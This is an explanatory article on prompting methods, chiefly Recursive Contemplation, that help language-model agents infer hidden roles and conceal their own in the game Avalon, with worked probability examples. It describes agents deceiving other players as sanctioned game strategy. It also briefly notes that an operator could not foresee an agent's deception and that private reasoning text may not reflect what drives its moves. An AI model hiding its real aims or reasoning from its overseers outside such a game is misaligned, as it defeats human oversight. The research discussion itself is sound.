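# Recursive and higher-order perspective-taking prompts for language-model agents in Avalon

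## Avalon, its roles, and what each player must hide or find out

Recursive perspective-taking prompts tell a language model, before it speaks, to infer the other participants' roles and then consider how its own words will look to them. Much of the work on such prompts uses Avalon, a hidden-role board game for five to ten people that Don Eskridge based on his earlier game, The Resistance. In Avalon, a few evil players pretend to be loyal, and the loyal majority tries to identify them by talking, voting and seeing which quests fail. *Avalon's Game of Thoughts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known set of prompts, Recursive Contemplation (ReCon). *Boosting LLM Agents with Recursive Contemplation for Effective Deception Handling* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) revised the account and added experiments. Both papers use the six-player game.

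### How a six-player game runs

Each player receives one role in secret. Merlin, Percival and two Loyal Servants of Arthur make up the loyal side, which most papers call the good side. Morgana and the Assassin are evil. The game opens with a night phase, when some roles receive private information (Ellawela, 2026, *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*). Morgana and the Assassin learn each other's identities. Merlin learns which two players are evil. Percival learns which two players are Merlin and Morgana, but not which is which, and the Loyal Servants learn nothing.

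The players then attempt up to five quests. For each quest, a leader proposes a team, everyone discusses the proposal, and the players vote on it. The teams have two, three, four, three and four players, in that order. If a majority approves, the team goes on the quest. If the vote is tied or a majority rejects the team, the next player becomes leader and proposes a new one. Versions differ on how many proposals can be rejected. In the published rules, according to Dized's *The Resistance*, an online rules guide, the evil side wins after five rejections in a row within one round. Ellawela's version approves the fifth proposal automatically, and Wang and colleagues' summary of the rules sets no limit. The published rules also let the leader vote, whereas the game log in Wang and colleagues' paper records votes only from the other five players. Readers comparing results across papers need to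 check for such differences.

Once the players approve a team, each member secretly plays a card that supports or sabotages the quest. Loyal players must support it. Evil players may do either, and a single sabotage card makes the quest fail. Everyone sees the cards but not who played them. A failed quest with three members proves that at least one of them is evil. A successful quest proves much less, because an evil member may have supported it to earn trust.

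The evil side wins if three quests fail. If three succeed, the loyal side wins unless the Assassin correctly identifies Merlin. According to Dized's *Ending the game and assassinating Merlin*, the Assassin names one loyal player as Merlin after a discussion. The loyal side therefore has to succeed at quests without making it obvious which player is guiding it.

The team sizes make this harder, because two of the five quests need four players and the loyal side has exactly four. For those quests, the only team without an evil player is the entire loyal side, so a leader who wants to choose it must know who both evil players are. Players may lie about their roles, beliefs and information but may not show their role cards, so discussion alone cannot prove who is evil.

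### What each role hides and looks for

Concealment here means keeping other players from inferring one's role or secret knowledge. Identification means working out which players are evil. The evil players know this from the start and instead need to find Merlin.

| Role | Knows at the start | Must conceal | Must find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merlin | Which two players are evil | Being Merlin, and knowing who is evil | Which loyal player is Percival, so as to guide Percival in particular |
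| Percival | Two players, one Merlin and one Morgana | Who Merlin is | Which of the two is Merlin; who the Assassin is |
| Loyal Servant (two) | Nothing beyond their own role | Little, unless they come to suspect who Merlin is | Both evil players |
| Morgana | Who the Assassin is | Being evil, while posing to Percival as Merlin | Who Merlin and Percival are |
| Assassin | Who Morgana is | Being evil | Who Merlin is |

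Players start with unequal information. For a Loyal Servant, any two of the other five players could be the evil pair, so there are ten possibilities. Percival has six, because either of two players could be Morgana and any of the remaining three could be the Assassin. Merlin already knows which two players are evil. The Assassin has four candidates for Merlin, so a blind guess would be right a quarter of the time.

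Discussion and play are supposed to shift these odds. *Long-Horizon Dialogue Understanding for Role Identification in the Game of Avalon* (2023) defines the task as estimating the probability of each role for each of the six players, given the chat so far and the state of the game. It uses a separate formula for finding Merlin, because the player searching for him can also use the evil side's private knowledge. The Assassin can therefore learn more than a Loyal Servant from the same remark. If a player voices a well-founded suspicion of Morgana, the Servant doesn't know whether it is correct, but the Assassin does and can consider how the speaker reached it.

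Loyal players therefore need to conceal things too. Merlin has information that the rest of the loyal side lacks, but cannot share it openly. Wang and colleagues use the role hint to warn a Merlin agent against accusing too much or being too helpful. Once Percival has worked out who Merlin is, Percival should act on Merlin's advice, but deferring too obviously to one player would point the Assassin towards that player. The Servants' role hint also includes an instruction to protect Merlin.

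Agents playing Merlin still seem to struggle to hide their role. In Ellawela's five-player games between agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, the Assassin named Merlin correctly in 67% to 100% of attempts, depending on how much reasoning the model did before acting. A random guess among the three loyal players would be right a third of the time. The figures are rough because each reasoning setting had only three or four attempts and the agents remembered earlier games against the same opponents.

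Hiding a role can also keep loyal players from identifying each other. In the game log that Wang and colleagues print, Morgana (Player 1) opens by proposing a team of Morgana and Percival (Player 3). Merlin (Player 2) replies only that caution matters at this stage and asks for a different team. This reply hides Merlin's role well, since any cautious player might have said it, but it is too bland to help Percival tell Merlin from Morgana. Percival, who knows that one of these two players is Merlin, backs Morgana's team and says that Player 2 should contribute more.

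Wang and colleagues discuss a similar puzzle. Player 1 proposes a team of Players 1 and 2, and Percival knows that one of them is Merlin and the other is Morgana. They argue that an expert would see at once that Player 1 is Morgana, because Merlin would never propose a team that includes a player he knows is evil. That seems too strong, since elsewhere in the same paper they praise a Merlin agent for putting a player it knew was evil on a quest team in order to look ignorant. If Merlins sometimes do that, Percival's inference is only probable, and it becomes weaker as Merlin gets better at hiding.

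The evil players have to look loyal for as long as possible, and Morgana must also look like Merlin to Percival. Their most effective cover is often to support an early quest and sabotage a later one. ReCon's prompts discourage this. Under the 2023 instruction for the quest vote, evil agents should sabotage by default, even if that risks revealing who they are. An agent that follows this instruction is easier to identify than a patient human, which can raise the loyal side's win rate against it.

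The agents do not always follow the default. In one game that Wang and colleagues reproduce, the Assassin goes on the first quest with Merlin and lets it succeed. A Loyal Servant then joins the same two players, and the second quest fails. Percival, played by a ReCon agent, concludes that the Servant must have caused the failure and wants to leave the Servant out. The paper presents this reasoning as strategic play, but the conclusion was wrong, though natural given that the Assassin had let the first quest succeed.

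### Orders of belief, and two ways of counting them

Psychologists call the ability to reason about other people's mental states theory of mind. They often grade it by depth, that is, by how many beliefs sit inside one another. Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026), in *OmniToM*, use the common count, in which a fact about the world has order 0 and each "believes that" adds one. The printed game, where Player 3 is Percival, gives an example:

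- Order 0: Player 3 is Percival.
- Order 1: Morgana believes that Player 3 is Percival.
- Order 2: Morgana believes that Merlin believes that Player 3 is Percival.

Any of these beliefs can be true while the others are false, and each matters for a different decision. Morgana uses the order-1 belief to choose whom to fool. She uses the order-2 belief to predict which player Merlin will aim hints at, and so to decide which hints to imitate or drown out.

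*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the number of nested beliefs in a sentence can overstate the reasoning it requires. "Morgana believes that Merlin believes that the Assassin is evil" also has order 2, yet anyone who has read the rules knows it is true, because the night phase determines both beliefs. The sentence about Percival is harder because the rules don't reveal to Merlin or Morgana who Percival is, so they have to form their beliefs from what they see and hear.

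ReCon uses the terms "first-order" and "second-order" differently, for two steps called perspective transitions. Wang and colleagues describe the first-order step as the agent's attempt to infer, from its own point of view, what others might be thinking, and the second-order step as its speculation about what others believe about it. In practice, the first-order step is a prompt to deduce the other players' roles from the game so far, and the second-order step is a prompt to consider how those players would take a speech the agent has drafted.

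The first-order step therefore concerns facts more than beliefs. "Player 3 is Percival" is usually counted as an order-0 statement. An agent can complete the step perfectly without considering whom Morgana takes to be Percival, or whether the Assassin has begun to suspect Merlin. A player's role determines what they want and what they learned in the night phase, but not what they have come to believe since.

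ReCon's labels match the usual count if the agent's own guess counts as a level. "I believe that Player 3 is Percival" then has order 1, and "I believe that Player 4 will take me for Merlin" has order 2. But the explanation of "first-order" as inferring what others think no longer fits, because a belief about someone else's belief already has order 2. Either way, the label on a prompt is a poor guide to what the agent must infer, and it is safer to rely on the wording.

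Later work has not settled what "first-order" and "second-order" mean. *AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a collection of annotated games from a version of Avalon without special roles, describes ReCon's first pass as inferring "first-order alignments", meaning who is good and who is evil. But it defines first-order attribution as working out what another player believes, and second-order attribution as working out what that player wants the agent to believe, and why. Its second-order question is therefore about what the agent hears, while ReCon's second-order step is about what the agent says. *AVCORP* also argues that a deceiver has to reason one order above the target. For example, Percival is trying to work out which of two players is Merlin, and Morgana has to track what Percival believes about this in order to change it.

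### Language-model agents and three ways they failed

In this research, an agent is a language model that plays one seat in the game through a fixed series of prompts. The prompts give the model the rules, its role, some hints on how to play that role, the discussion so far, and a task such as proposing a team or casting a vote. The model's written reply becomes its move. Wang and colleagues ask for the decision in square brackets so that a program can read the votes. Speeches go into a shared log, which the other agents receive on their turns.

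In 2023, the usual way to get better decisions out of such a model was chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting, which Jason Wei and colleagues had introduced the year before. The prompt gets the model to write out intermediate steps before it answers, either through worked examples or a short instruction to think step by step. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reviews the evidence that this improves performance on mathematics and logic. Developers later trained models to reason this way without being prompted. *Exstill* (2026) recounts that by the end of 2024, OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train its o1 models to produce a long chain of thought before answering. The first ReCon experiments came before that change, and their main baseline was an agent with CoT prompting.

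In a hidden-role game, an agent that reasons well in writing has to write down what it must hide. Merlin cannot think through a team proposal without mentioning who is evil, and if the other players see that text, the good side loses. ReCon therefore splits the agent's answer into private thought, labeled THINK, and public speech, labeled SPEAK, and only the speech enters the shared log.

Agents of that time played badly. *From Text to Tactic*, which introduced the test environment *AvalonBench* in 2023, reports that ChatGPT won 22.2% of its games on the loyal side against simple rule-based evil players. A rule-based program in ChatGPT's place won 38.2%. These win rates don't show where the agents went wrong, but Wang and colleagues give three examples of CoT agents making mistakes.

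In one example, the Assassin argues that the team needs "balance" and that swapping a loyal player for an evil one would help expose the evil side. A Loyal Servant accepts this and reasons that an evil player can improve the quest's chances. This is close to the worst conclusion it could reach, since a single sabotage card can make a quest fail. The agent judges the argument by how reasonable it sounds and doesn't ask who might gain from it, so it never begins to work out who is evil.

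In another case, an agent playing Merlin objected to a team that included an evil player by announcing, "As Merlin, my instincts hint toward them". The suspicion was correct, and the agent could have voiced it safely by pointing out that the suspect had been on a failed quest, as any player could have done. Instead, it revealed its role, which told the Assassin whom to name in the final guess.

In the remaining example, Morgana proposes a team without the Assassin, publicly citing the Assassin's part in a failed quest. Her real purpose is to win the loyal side's trust, and nothing in the agent's output reveals it. This is strong play in Avalon, and a failure only from the point of view of the person running the agent. Wang and colleagues object that this person could not see the deception coming and so could not step in.

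Wang and colleagues' remedy is private THINK text, which helps only to the extent that it reflects what drives the agent's choices. They concede that this is hard to establish. Their evidence is that the private thoughts in their game logs consistently fit the role's interests, but plausible text that had no influence on the move would fit them too. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, a later paper, gives some grounds for doubt, noting that reasoning models include their true reasoning in what they write at least some of the time, but not always.

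## Prompting an agent to work out the other players' roles

A ReCon agent begins each turn by guessing the other players' roles, then thinks privately about what to do and drafts a speech. Wang and colleagues call this first stage formulation contemplation. In a second stage, the agent revises the draft before the other players hear it.

### From role guess to draft speech

Wang and colleagues write the stage as a short series of formulas. Without the player numbers and the names of the prompts, they are:

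1. G′ ~ PT1(H, I, G)
2. T ~ Think(H, I, G′)
3. S ~ Speak(T, G′, H, I)

The sign ~ means that the model generates the text on the left after reading what is in the brackets. The model samples its words at random, so the same game can produce different guesses on different runs. H is the discussion log, I is the private information the agent gets from its role, and G is the agent's latest guess about everyone's role. The first-order step, PT1, uses these to produce a new guess, G′, which replaces G. The agent then uses G′ to write a private thought, T, and uses both G′ and T to draft a speech, S.

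In one example, an agent playing Merlin knows that Player 3 is evil and is responding to a proposed team that includes an evil player. The agent privately reasons that it must reject the team without revealing its own identity. Aloud, it says only that it would rather stay with the team that succeeded before, a reason any player could have given.

In these formulas, the role guess is the only private text that passes from one turn to the next. The second stage rewrites the thought and the speech but not the guess, so a wrong guess remains until the agent's next turn. In their ChatGPT experiments, Wang and colleagues used the weaker model, GPT-3.5, for the initial thoughts and speeches and GPT-4 for the revisions.

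### What the prompt asks for

Wang and colleagues publish a condensed version of the first-order prompt. It tells the agent its player number, its role and the current situation, and instructs it to analyze the other players. The 2024 version also includes the current round's dialogue. The agent should then consider five things:

- **Quest outcomes.** These are the hardest evidence in the game, because players can lie about their roles but not about how many sabotage cards appeared.
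- **The role list.** This reminds the agent how many players hold each role. A guess with three evil players or two Merlins must be wrong.
- **Level of certainty.** The agent labels each guess "Certain" or "Unknown", which should stop it from treating a hunch as a fact when it plans its move.
- **Players who disclose evil roles.** The agent should be wary of anyone who has claimed or hinted at being Morgana or the Assassin. People rarely do this, but the language models of 2023 sometimes gave themselves away.
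- **Prior guesses.** The agent sees its earlier estimates and should reflect on them without relying on them alone.

The list omits the votes on proposed teams, which carry some information because an evil player has a reason to reject a team made up entirely of loyal players. The condensed prompt also does not suggest a method, such as listing the evil pairs that are still possible, so the model has to find one itself.

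One more prompt produces both the thought and the draft speech. Under the heading THINK, the agent plans from the game's history, considers whether others may be deceiving it, and breaks its role's main objective into a sequence of smaller goals. Under SPEAK, it turns the result into something it can say aloud. A separate task prompt covers the current decision. For example, when proposing a team, loyal agents should aim for a team with no evil players, and evil agents should aim for a team with exactly one evil player.

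### What a correct answer looks like

The rule that only evil players can make a quest fail is enough to work out what a good role guess should contain.

Suppose the agent is a Loyal Servant in seat 6. Each of Players 1 to 5 belongs to four of the ten possible evil pairs, so each has a 40% chance of being evil. Players 1 and 2 go on the first quest, and it fails. At least one of them must be evil, which rules out the three pairs drawn entirely from Players 3, 4 and 5 and leaves seven. Players 1 and 2 each appear in four of those seven pairs, and Players 3, 4 and 5 each appear in two.

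Players 3 and 4 then go on the second quest with the Servant, and it fails too. The Servant knows it supported the quest, so Player 3 or Player 4 must be evil. Only four pairs of evil players fit both failures: 1 and 3, 1 and 4, 2 and 3, or 2 and 4. None includes Player 5, so Player 5 must be loyal.

| Chance of being evil | At the start | After the first failure | After the second failure |
|---|---|---|---|
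| Players 1 and 2, each | 4 in 10 (40%) | 4 in 7 (57%) | 2 in 4 (50%) |
| Players 3 and 4, each | 4 in 10 (40%) | 2 in 7 (29%) | 2 in 4 (50%) |
| Player 5 | 4 in 10 (40%) | 2 in 7 (29%) | 0 |

The chances in each column add up to two evil players, which is a quick way to check an agent's answer.

The middle column is approximate because it treats the seven pairs as equally likely, and the number of sabotage cards can make some pairs more likely than others. Two cards would prove that Players 1 and 2 were both evil. A single card makes that pair less likely, since one of them would have had to choose not to sabotage. If evil players independently sabotage 70% of the time, then after a single card Players 1 and 2 each have about a 55% chance of being evil and the others each have about 30%, which is close to the simple count. The last column needs no such correction if each quest showed one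 card, because every remaining pair puts one evil player on each team.

After two failures, the correct answer in the prompt's terms is that Player 5 is loyal ("Certain") and Players 1 to 4 are "Unknown". These labels omit that exactly one of Players 1 and 2 is evil, and so is exactly one of Players 3 and 4. The Servant needs this information for the next quest, which requires four players. An all-loyal team must consist of the Servant, Player 5 and the loyal member of each pair, and picking at random from each pair would produce that team one time in four. Any evidence that Player 1 is loyal is equally strong evidence that Player 2 is evil.

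The Servant can also argue for Player 5 in public without revealing anything. The two failed quests had no members in common, so each included one of the two evil players, and everyone can see that Player 5, who was on neither, is loyal.

Working out every player's role is harder than identifying the evil pair. For the Servant, there are ten possible evil pairs. Each pair allows two ways to assign Morgana and the Assassin, and six ways to assign Merlin, Percival and the other Servant, for a total of 120 possible arrangements.

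### Why a successful quest proves less

A success would be just as informative if evil players always sabotaged. If Players 1 and 2 succeeded on the first quest, both would be loyal and only three possible evil pairs would remain. But evil players may support a quest, so how much a success reveals depends on how often they do. If they support quests 30% of the time, the success lowers each team member's chance of being evil from 40% to about 20%. If they support 80% of the time, it falls only to 36%, and if they always support the first quest, it stays at 40%.

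This explains why the Percival agent wrongly blamed a Loyal Servant when a quest failed with Merlin and the Assassin also on the team. Given Percival's private hint, five evil pairs were still possible, and the Servant and the Assassin each appeared in two of them. The Servant looked more suspicious than the Assassin only because Merlin and the Assassin had been on the first quest, which succeeded. If evil players support 30% of quests, the Servant's chance of being evil is about 64% and the Assassin's is 19%. If they support 80%, the chances are 46% and 37%. Percival's suspicion was therefore reasonable if evil players usually sabotage quests, but weak if they usually support them. The agent's speech did not mention that the Assassin might have supported the first quest on purpose.

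### How the step goes wrong

Some agents repeat their private hint without inferring anything from it. In the example where Player 1 proposes a team of Merlin and Morgana, the Percival agent says that one is Merlin and the other Morgana, but that it does "not know who is who". The proposal is evidence that Player 1 is Morgana, although Merlin might occasionally propose such a team as cover. If Morgana were four times as likely as Merlin to propose this team, Percival should put the chance that Player 1 is Morgana at 80%.

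Other agents contradict the hint. Another Percival agent begins its private thought by noting that Players 1 and 6 are Merlin and Morgana in some order, but later in the same thought it names Players 3 and 6 instead. The hint rules Player 3 out of both roles. Wang and colleagues attribute this to limited logic or to hallucination (the model making something up). A program could catch this kind of error by comparing each guess with the hint.

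Agents also misremember the public record, and careful deduction can't correct a role guess that starts from the wrong quest team. In the full game log that Wang and colleagues print, Player 6 says that Player 4 did well on the first quest, but the team was Player 3 and Player 6 itself.

In an example from Wang and colleagues, a Loyal Servant in seat 5 correctly excluded Player 4 from the final quest because Player 4 was on both failed teams. They credit the first-order step with this success, but the agent's stated reasoning was incomplete, since the quest results proved that Player 4 was evil. Players 1, 4, 5 and 6 had gone on one failed quest, which drew two sabotage cards. The Servant knew it had not played either, so both evil players had to be among 1, 4 and 6, which cleared Players 2 and 3. The other failed team was Players 2 and 4, and with Player 2 cleared, Player 4 had to be evil.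 The agent instead defended Player 2 for having "only failed once" and behaving consistently since. Its private guess may have been better than its speech, but the log does not show it. The chain-of-thought agent in the same position did worse, proposing to bring Player 4 onto the team for the sake of unpredictability and balance.

Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models*, isolate the counting problem in a small puzzle. Two of five players are evil. Alice and Bob go on a quest that fails, and Carol and Dave go on another that also fails. Each evil player has a 70% chance of failing a quest. The task is to work out how likely each player is to be evil. In the answer printed in the paper, a language model gives everyone 50%, on the grounds that each person appears in half of the possible pairs.

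Eve was on neither team, so she cannot be evil, and the other four each have a 50% chance of being evil. The 70% figure makes no difference, because every possible pair has one evil player on each team. The model's answer of 50% for all five players also fails the quick check, because it adds up to two and a half evil players instead of two. The 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 failed the puzzle. Larger models solved it, but Rahimirad and colleagues found that they too struggled in longer games where they had to weigh social evidence.

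These examples show what kinds of mistakes occur, but not how often. In 2023, *Long-Horizon Dialogue Understanding for Role Identification in the Game of Avalon* compared language models with people on 20 games played by humans and found that the models did worse. The step is useful despite its errors, since agents in Wang and colleagues' test games won less often without it.

### Earlier guesses and how to express doubt

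Carrying the last guess forward saves the agent from inferring the other players' roles from scratch every turn, but it can also anchor the agent to that guess. If the agent forms a suspicion from a vague remark in the first round, the next prompt presents it as the agent's own earlier judgment, and the model may look for reasons to keep it. ReCon's only safeguard is the instruction not to rely solely on earlier guesses. Wang and colleagues tested removing the whole first-order step, but not removing only the earlier guesses, so it is unknown how much anchoring occurs.

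The model may also count the same evidence twice. A proper update combines the earlier belief with whatever has happened since. ReCon's formula gives the model the earlier guess together with the existing log, which includes events that already shaped that guess. Counting a failed quest twice does no harm, because it rules out the same pairs each time, but counting a successful quest twice can distort the estimate. In the example where evil players support 30% of the time, one success lowers a team member's chance of being evil to about 20%, and counting it again lowers that chance to 8%. Models do not carry out this arithmetic explicitly, but they can become overconfident in the same way.

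The two labels leave out much of what the agent knows. After the first failure in the counting example, all five players are "Unknown", although Players 1 and 2 are twice as likely to be evil as the others. A Percival who is 80% sure that Player 1 is Morgana must either overstate that belief or leave it out. Numbers would preserve these differences, but a model can produce precise numbers that are wrong, as the answer to the five-player puzzle shows. Alternatively, the model could list the pairs of players it thinks could be the evil ones, and a program could check the list and do the counting.

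Rahimirad and colleagues ask the language model in their agent, GRAIL, only whether its belief that a player is evil should increase, decrease or stay the same. A program sets the numerical value of that belief because, they explain, language models often have trouble interpreting, manipulating and producing numerical data.

### Tracking beliefs outside the language model

GRAIL (Graph Reasoning Agent Informed through Language) tracks beliefs about roles in a factor graph, a network of unknown quantities connected by functions called factors, which score how well particular values fit together. Each player has a node whose value is either loyal or evil. Other nodes record each quest's team, vote and result. One factor gives a score of zero to any combination of roles that doesn't have exactly two evil players.

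The other factors estimate how likely each player is to be evil, given the teams, votes and results so far. Rahimirad and colleagues trained a small neural network to make these estimates, using data from more than 100,000 human games without the chat, although about 2,500 to 5,000 games would have been enough. The training gives GRAIL evidence that the counting example lacks about how people vote and how often evil players let a quest succeed. But the network has to learn that a failed quest needs an evil member, because the only rule built into the graph is the number of evil players.

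The program combines the factors by passing numerical messages between the nodes until the beliefs settle, or for at most 20 rounds. It uses a method called max-product, which compares the most probable complete set of roles in which a player is evil with the most probable set in which that player is loyal. The result is not the share of possible pairs that include the player. If the seven pairs left after the first failure were equally likely, max-product would give all five players 50%, because each is in some pairs but not others. It would still give Player 5 zero after the second failure. Any finer differences in suspicion have to come from the learned estimates.

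The language model adds an interpretation of the conversation, which the game record lacks. It receives the chat and the current beliefs, and outputs "increase", "decrease" or "same" for each player. By default, each player starts the calculation with a 50% chance of being evil. The program raises or lowers that figure by a set amount, beta, which is small in early rounds and larger later. The calculation restarts from 50% each time, so old opinions do not accumulate in the arithmetic.

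The prompt can still anchor the model to its earlier beliefs. The model sees those beliefs when it judges the chat, and Rahimirad and colleagues tell it to consider whether a player's beliefs match its own or go against the group. The model can then treat disagreement as a sign of evil, which would make a loyal player look suspicious for correctly spotting that the group is wrong.

The quality of the reading depends on the model. Rahimirad and colleagues used F1 to score the answers as predictions of who was evil. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed evil players and false accusations. Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters scored 0.47, 0.60 and 0.73. Raising beta from 0.05 to 0.25 cut the accuracy of GRAIL's beliefs from 0.89 to 0.76 with the smallest model, but made almost no difference with the largest. A weak model's impressions should therefore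 carry little weight.

GRAIL still won 75% of its games without the language evidence, using the smallest model to write its messages. The full version did better, and reached confident, accurate beliefs by the third round instead of the fourth or fifth. Using only the language model's judgments worked much worse with small models. The graph therefore contributes a good deal to GRAIL's strong results against other agents and people.

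The beliefs then control the agent's moves directly. When GRAIL leads, it proposes the players it considers most likely to be loyal. After the first round, it approves a team only if it puts every member's chance of being evil below 50%. The language model writes the messages but cannot change the vote. About 25% of these messages contradicted the game record when GRAIL used the smallest Llama model, and 9% did with the largest.

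GRAIL plays only the loyal side, in a version of Avalon without Merlin, Percival or the other special roles. It has no private hints to use and no role to protect, so it addresses only part of the problem that ReCon's first-order step is meant for.

*CSP4SDG*, by Xu, Meng and colleagues, infers every player's role with a constraint solver, a program that removes the role assignments the evidence rules out and scores the rest. Percival's hint is one of the constraints. If a quest produces two sabotage cards, the solver discards any assignment with fewer than two evil players on that team. A successful quest does not rule out any assignments. Votes on teams and claims such as "I am Percival" affect only the scores, since players can use either to mislead.

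Xu and colleagues tested the solver on 21 human games, measuring the average probability it gave to each player's true role. It scored 0.69 to 0.76 from Percival's seat, depending on how much of the softer evidence it used, and 0.56 to 0.60 from a Loyal Servant's seat. GPT-4o-mini, given the full chat and asked directly for the probabilities, scored 0.16 from Percival's seat and 0.13 from the Servant's. They calculated that random guessing would have scored 0.40 and 0.33, respectively. Larger models, including GPT-4.1, did little better from the Servant's seat.

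Scores this low probably reflect more than poor deduction. A Servant that was sure of its own role and wrong about everyone else would still score 0.17, so the models may also have had trouble filling in the table of probabilities. Adding the solver's results to the prompt raised GPT-4o-mini's score as Percival to between 0.44 and 0.48, but its score as a Servant stayed at 0.11 to 0.13. As a Servant, the model failed to copy the much better estimates in its prompt. This supports GRAIL's design, in which the calculated beliefs decide the vote without passing through the language model again.

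## Prompting an agent to check how its words will be heard

An agent that has correctly worked out who is evil can still lose the game by saying so too plainly. ReCon's second stage, refinement contemplation, is meant to catch such mistakes before the agent speaks. The agent starts with the private thought and draft speech from the first stage and receives two more prompts. In the second-order step, it considers how the other players would take the draft. The refinement prompt then has it rewrite both the thought and the speech.

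### The two prompts

Wang and colleagues write the stage as two formulas in the notation of the first stage, where H is the log, I the agent's private information, T its thought and S its draft speech:

1. O ~ PT2(S, I, H)
2. T′, S′ ~ Refine(T, S, H, O, I)

The first formula describes the second-order step, in which the model reads the draft speech, the private information and the log, and writes O, an analysis of how the other roles would understand the speech. It then reads O alongside the original thought and speech, and writes a new thought, T′, and a new speech, S′. The other players hear only S′.

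The second-order prompt tells the agent to consider how each role would see its draft and probably react, and to look for clues in the draft that might reveal the agent's own role. The prompt has to cover both good and evil roles, because a remark that helps Percival can be fatal if the Assassin understands it too.

The earlier prompts address the model as the player, but the refinement prompt makes it an observer, beginning "You're observing Player", followed by the player's number and role. It asks whether the player's actions fit the role and how to improve the player's chances of winning, and it reminds the model that thoughts are private and speeches public. It also includes the puzzling instruction "Keep role hint in public dialogue." Taken literally, this tells the agent to hint at its secret role in its speech, the opposite of the stage's purpose. The published prompts are condensed,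 so the full wording may be clearer, but anyone rebuilding the agent from the paper should rewrite that line.

### The steps behind one speech

The published algorithm produces a speech as follows:

1. Choose the task prompt for the current decision, such as discussing a proposed team.
2. Sample a new guess about everyone's role.
3. Replace the old guess with the new one.
4. Sample a private thought, using the new guess and the task prompt.
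5. Sample a draft speech, using the thought, the guess and the task prompt.
6. Sample an analysis of how the other roles would take the draft.
7. Sample a revised thought and a revised speech, using the analysis and the task prompt.
8. Add the revised speech to the log, where the next player will read it.

Despite the method's name, the check runs only once. The model never examines the revised speech from the other players' point of view, so any leak introduced in rewriting goes into the log.

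Step 6 also doesn't receive the role guess from step 2. This matters little to Merlin, who is told which players are evil. But a Loyal Servant who suspects that Player 3 is the Assassin must infer this again from the log to predict how Player 3 will react. Otherwise, the agent can imagine what "the Assassin" would think, but without knowing which player that is.

After its turn, the agent does not keep its analysis of how the other players will hear its words. It carries forward its opinion of them, but no record of what they think of it. An agent playing Merlin that has gradually attracted the Assassin's attention therefore has to notice this again each turn.

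Another risk is that the model may treat the agent's private information as obvious to players who lack it. The prompt has to include this information so that the model can avoid revealing it. A builder could reduce the risk by asking about each listener in a separate prompt that contains only what that listener knows, though this requires more model calls.

Other versions of ReCon may not include this check. Saad and colleagues use the refinement pass to examine a suspect's aims, whether the evidence is sufficient, and consistency between rounds, so they do not test whether an agent can judge how its words will sound to others.

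### A speech by Merlin

In the main example from Wang and colleagues, Player 1 is Morgana and Player 6 is Merlin. Morgana, posing as Merlin, asks to join the quest team, and a Loyal Servant believes her. The Merlin agent first thinks privately that Player 1 is evil and that it should be careful. It then drafts a speech saying that the team can include Player 1 even though Player 1 is evil. The draft reveals what Merlin knows and recommends taking a likely saboteur.

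The example sums up the second-order step in one line: hinting at Player 1's role would expose Merlin. The rules of the game make it possible to fill in the reactions:

| Listener | Reaction to the draft | Reaction to the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Assassin, who knows Player 1 is Morgana | The claim is true, and only Merlin could be sure of it | Any loyal player might say this |
| Percival, who knows Players 1 and 6 are Merlin and Morgana | Merlin could say this truthfully, or Morgana could say it falsely | The failed quest is some evidence against Player 1 |
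| Loyal Servant | How does Player 6 know, and why take an evil player? | This is a reason to be careful that anyone can check |

In the revised thought, Merlin must subtly keep Player 1 off the team, but in the revised speech Merlin says only that Player 1 seems a bit suspicious, particularly after the previous failed quest. Refinement changed the plan as well as the wording, since the draft would have let Player 1 join. The new excuse works only if Player 1 was on the failed quest, because everyone can see who went.

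How much a remark gives away depends on how much more likely Merlin is to make it than another loyal player is. The Assassin starts with four equally likely candidates, so if Merlin is r times as likely as another loyal player to make the remark, the chance that the speaker is Merlin becomes r/(r + 3).

Suppose Merlin always names the two evil players, while the other loyal players name two suspects at random. A random guess is right one time in ten, so when someone names the correct pair, r is 10 and the Assassin can be 77% sure that the speaker is Merlin. If Merlin is only 1.25 times as likely as the others to voice a suspicion after a failed quest, the Assassin can be only 29% sure, which is little better than a blind guess. ReCon does not calculate r, but its imagined Assassin should be estimating it.

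In another game, a chain-of-thought Merlin nearly exposed itself by remarking that Players 1 and 6, the two evil players, had been quiet. A ReCon Merlin instead hid what it knew. Player 4 had proposed a team of Players 1, 2, 4 and 5, and Merlin offered a "revised team" of the same four players, although it knew that Player 1 was the Assassin. It argued publicly that the others could learn from watching Player 1.

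That speech hides Merlin well, because Merlin is less likely than other loyal players to recommend someone he knows is evil. Wang and colleagues praise it as strategic foresight. But each side had won one quest, and a sabotage would have left the evil side one failed quest from victory, so the disguise may not have been worth the risk.

Refinement can also remove too much. In a different example, the agent first drafts a warning against including "Player 3, who is Morgana". It then drops the warning, agrees with a suggestion to test new players, and recommends considering Players 4 and 5. The revised message reveals almost nothing to the Assassin, but it is just as uninformative to the loyal side. The second-order prompt specifically mentions leaks but covers reactions only in general terms. A Merlin agent would also benefit from a direct question about what Percival will learn.

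### The same sequence for Morgana

Good and evil agents get the same second-order and refinement prompts, except for the details filled into them, including the agent's role and the result it should pursue. Merlin's goal is to avoid the Assassin's attention, while Morgana's is to pass as loyal and make Percival think she is Merlin.

In the example where Morgana leaves the Assassin, Player 4, off her team, she privately reasons that she must subtly help the evil side and can gain trust by joining a team of loyal players. She then proposes Players 1, 2, 3 and herself, citing Player 4's failed quest.

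The example omits the draft and the imagined reactions, so the ones here are hypothetical. Suppose Morgana had written, "Player 4 has drawn too much attention, so we should leave him out this time." A Loyal Servant might ask why she cares about the attention on Player 4 rather than his loyalty. Percival might hear one evil player discussing another. Merlin already knows she is evil, so no wording can fool him, but a careless remark would give him a public reason to accuse her. The Assassin is her ally and poses no threat. The revision should therefore mention only the failed quest, which gives everyone a legitimate reason to distrust Player 4.

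Morgana's final speech now relies on the same kind of evidence as Merlin's. Both players cite a failed quest to cast suspicion on an evil player, and both hide how they know that player's role. The similarity helps Morgana because Percival would expect Merlin to expose an evil player.

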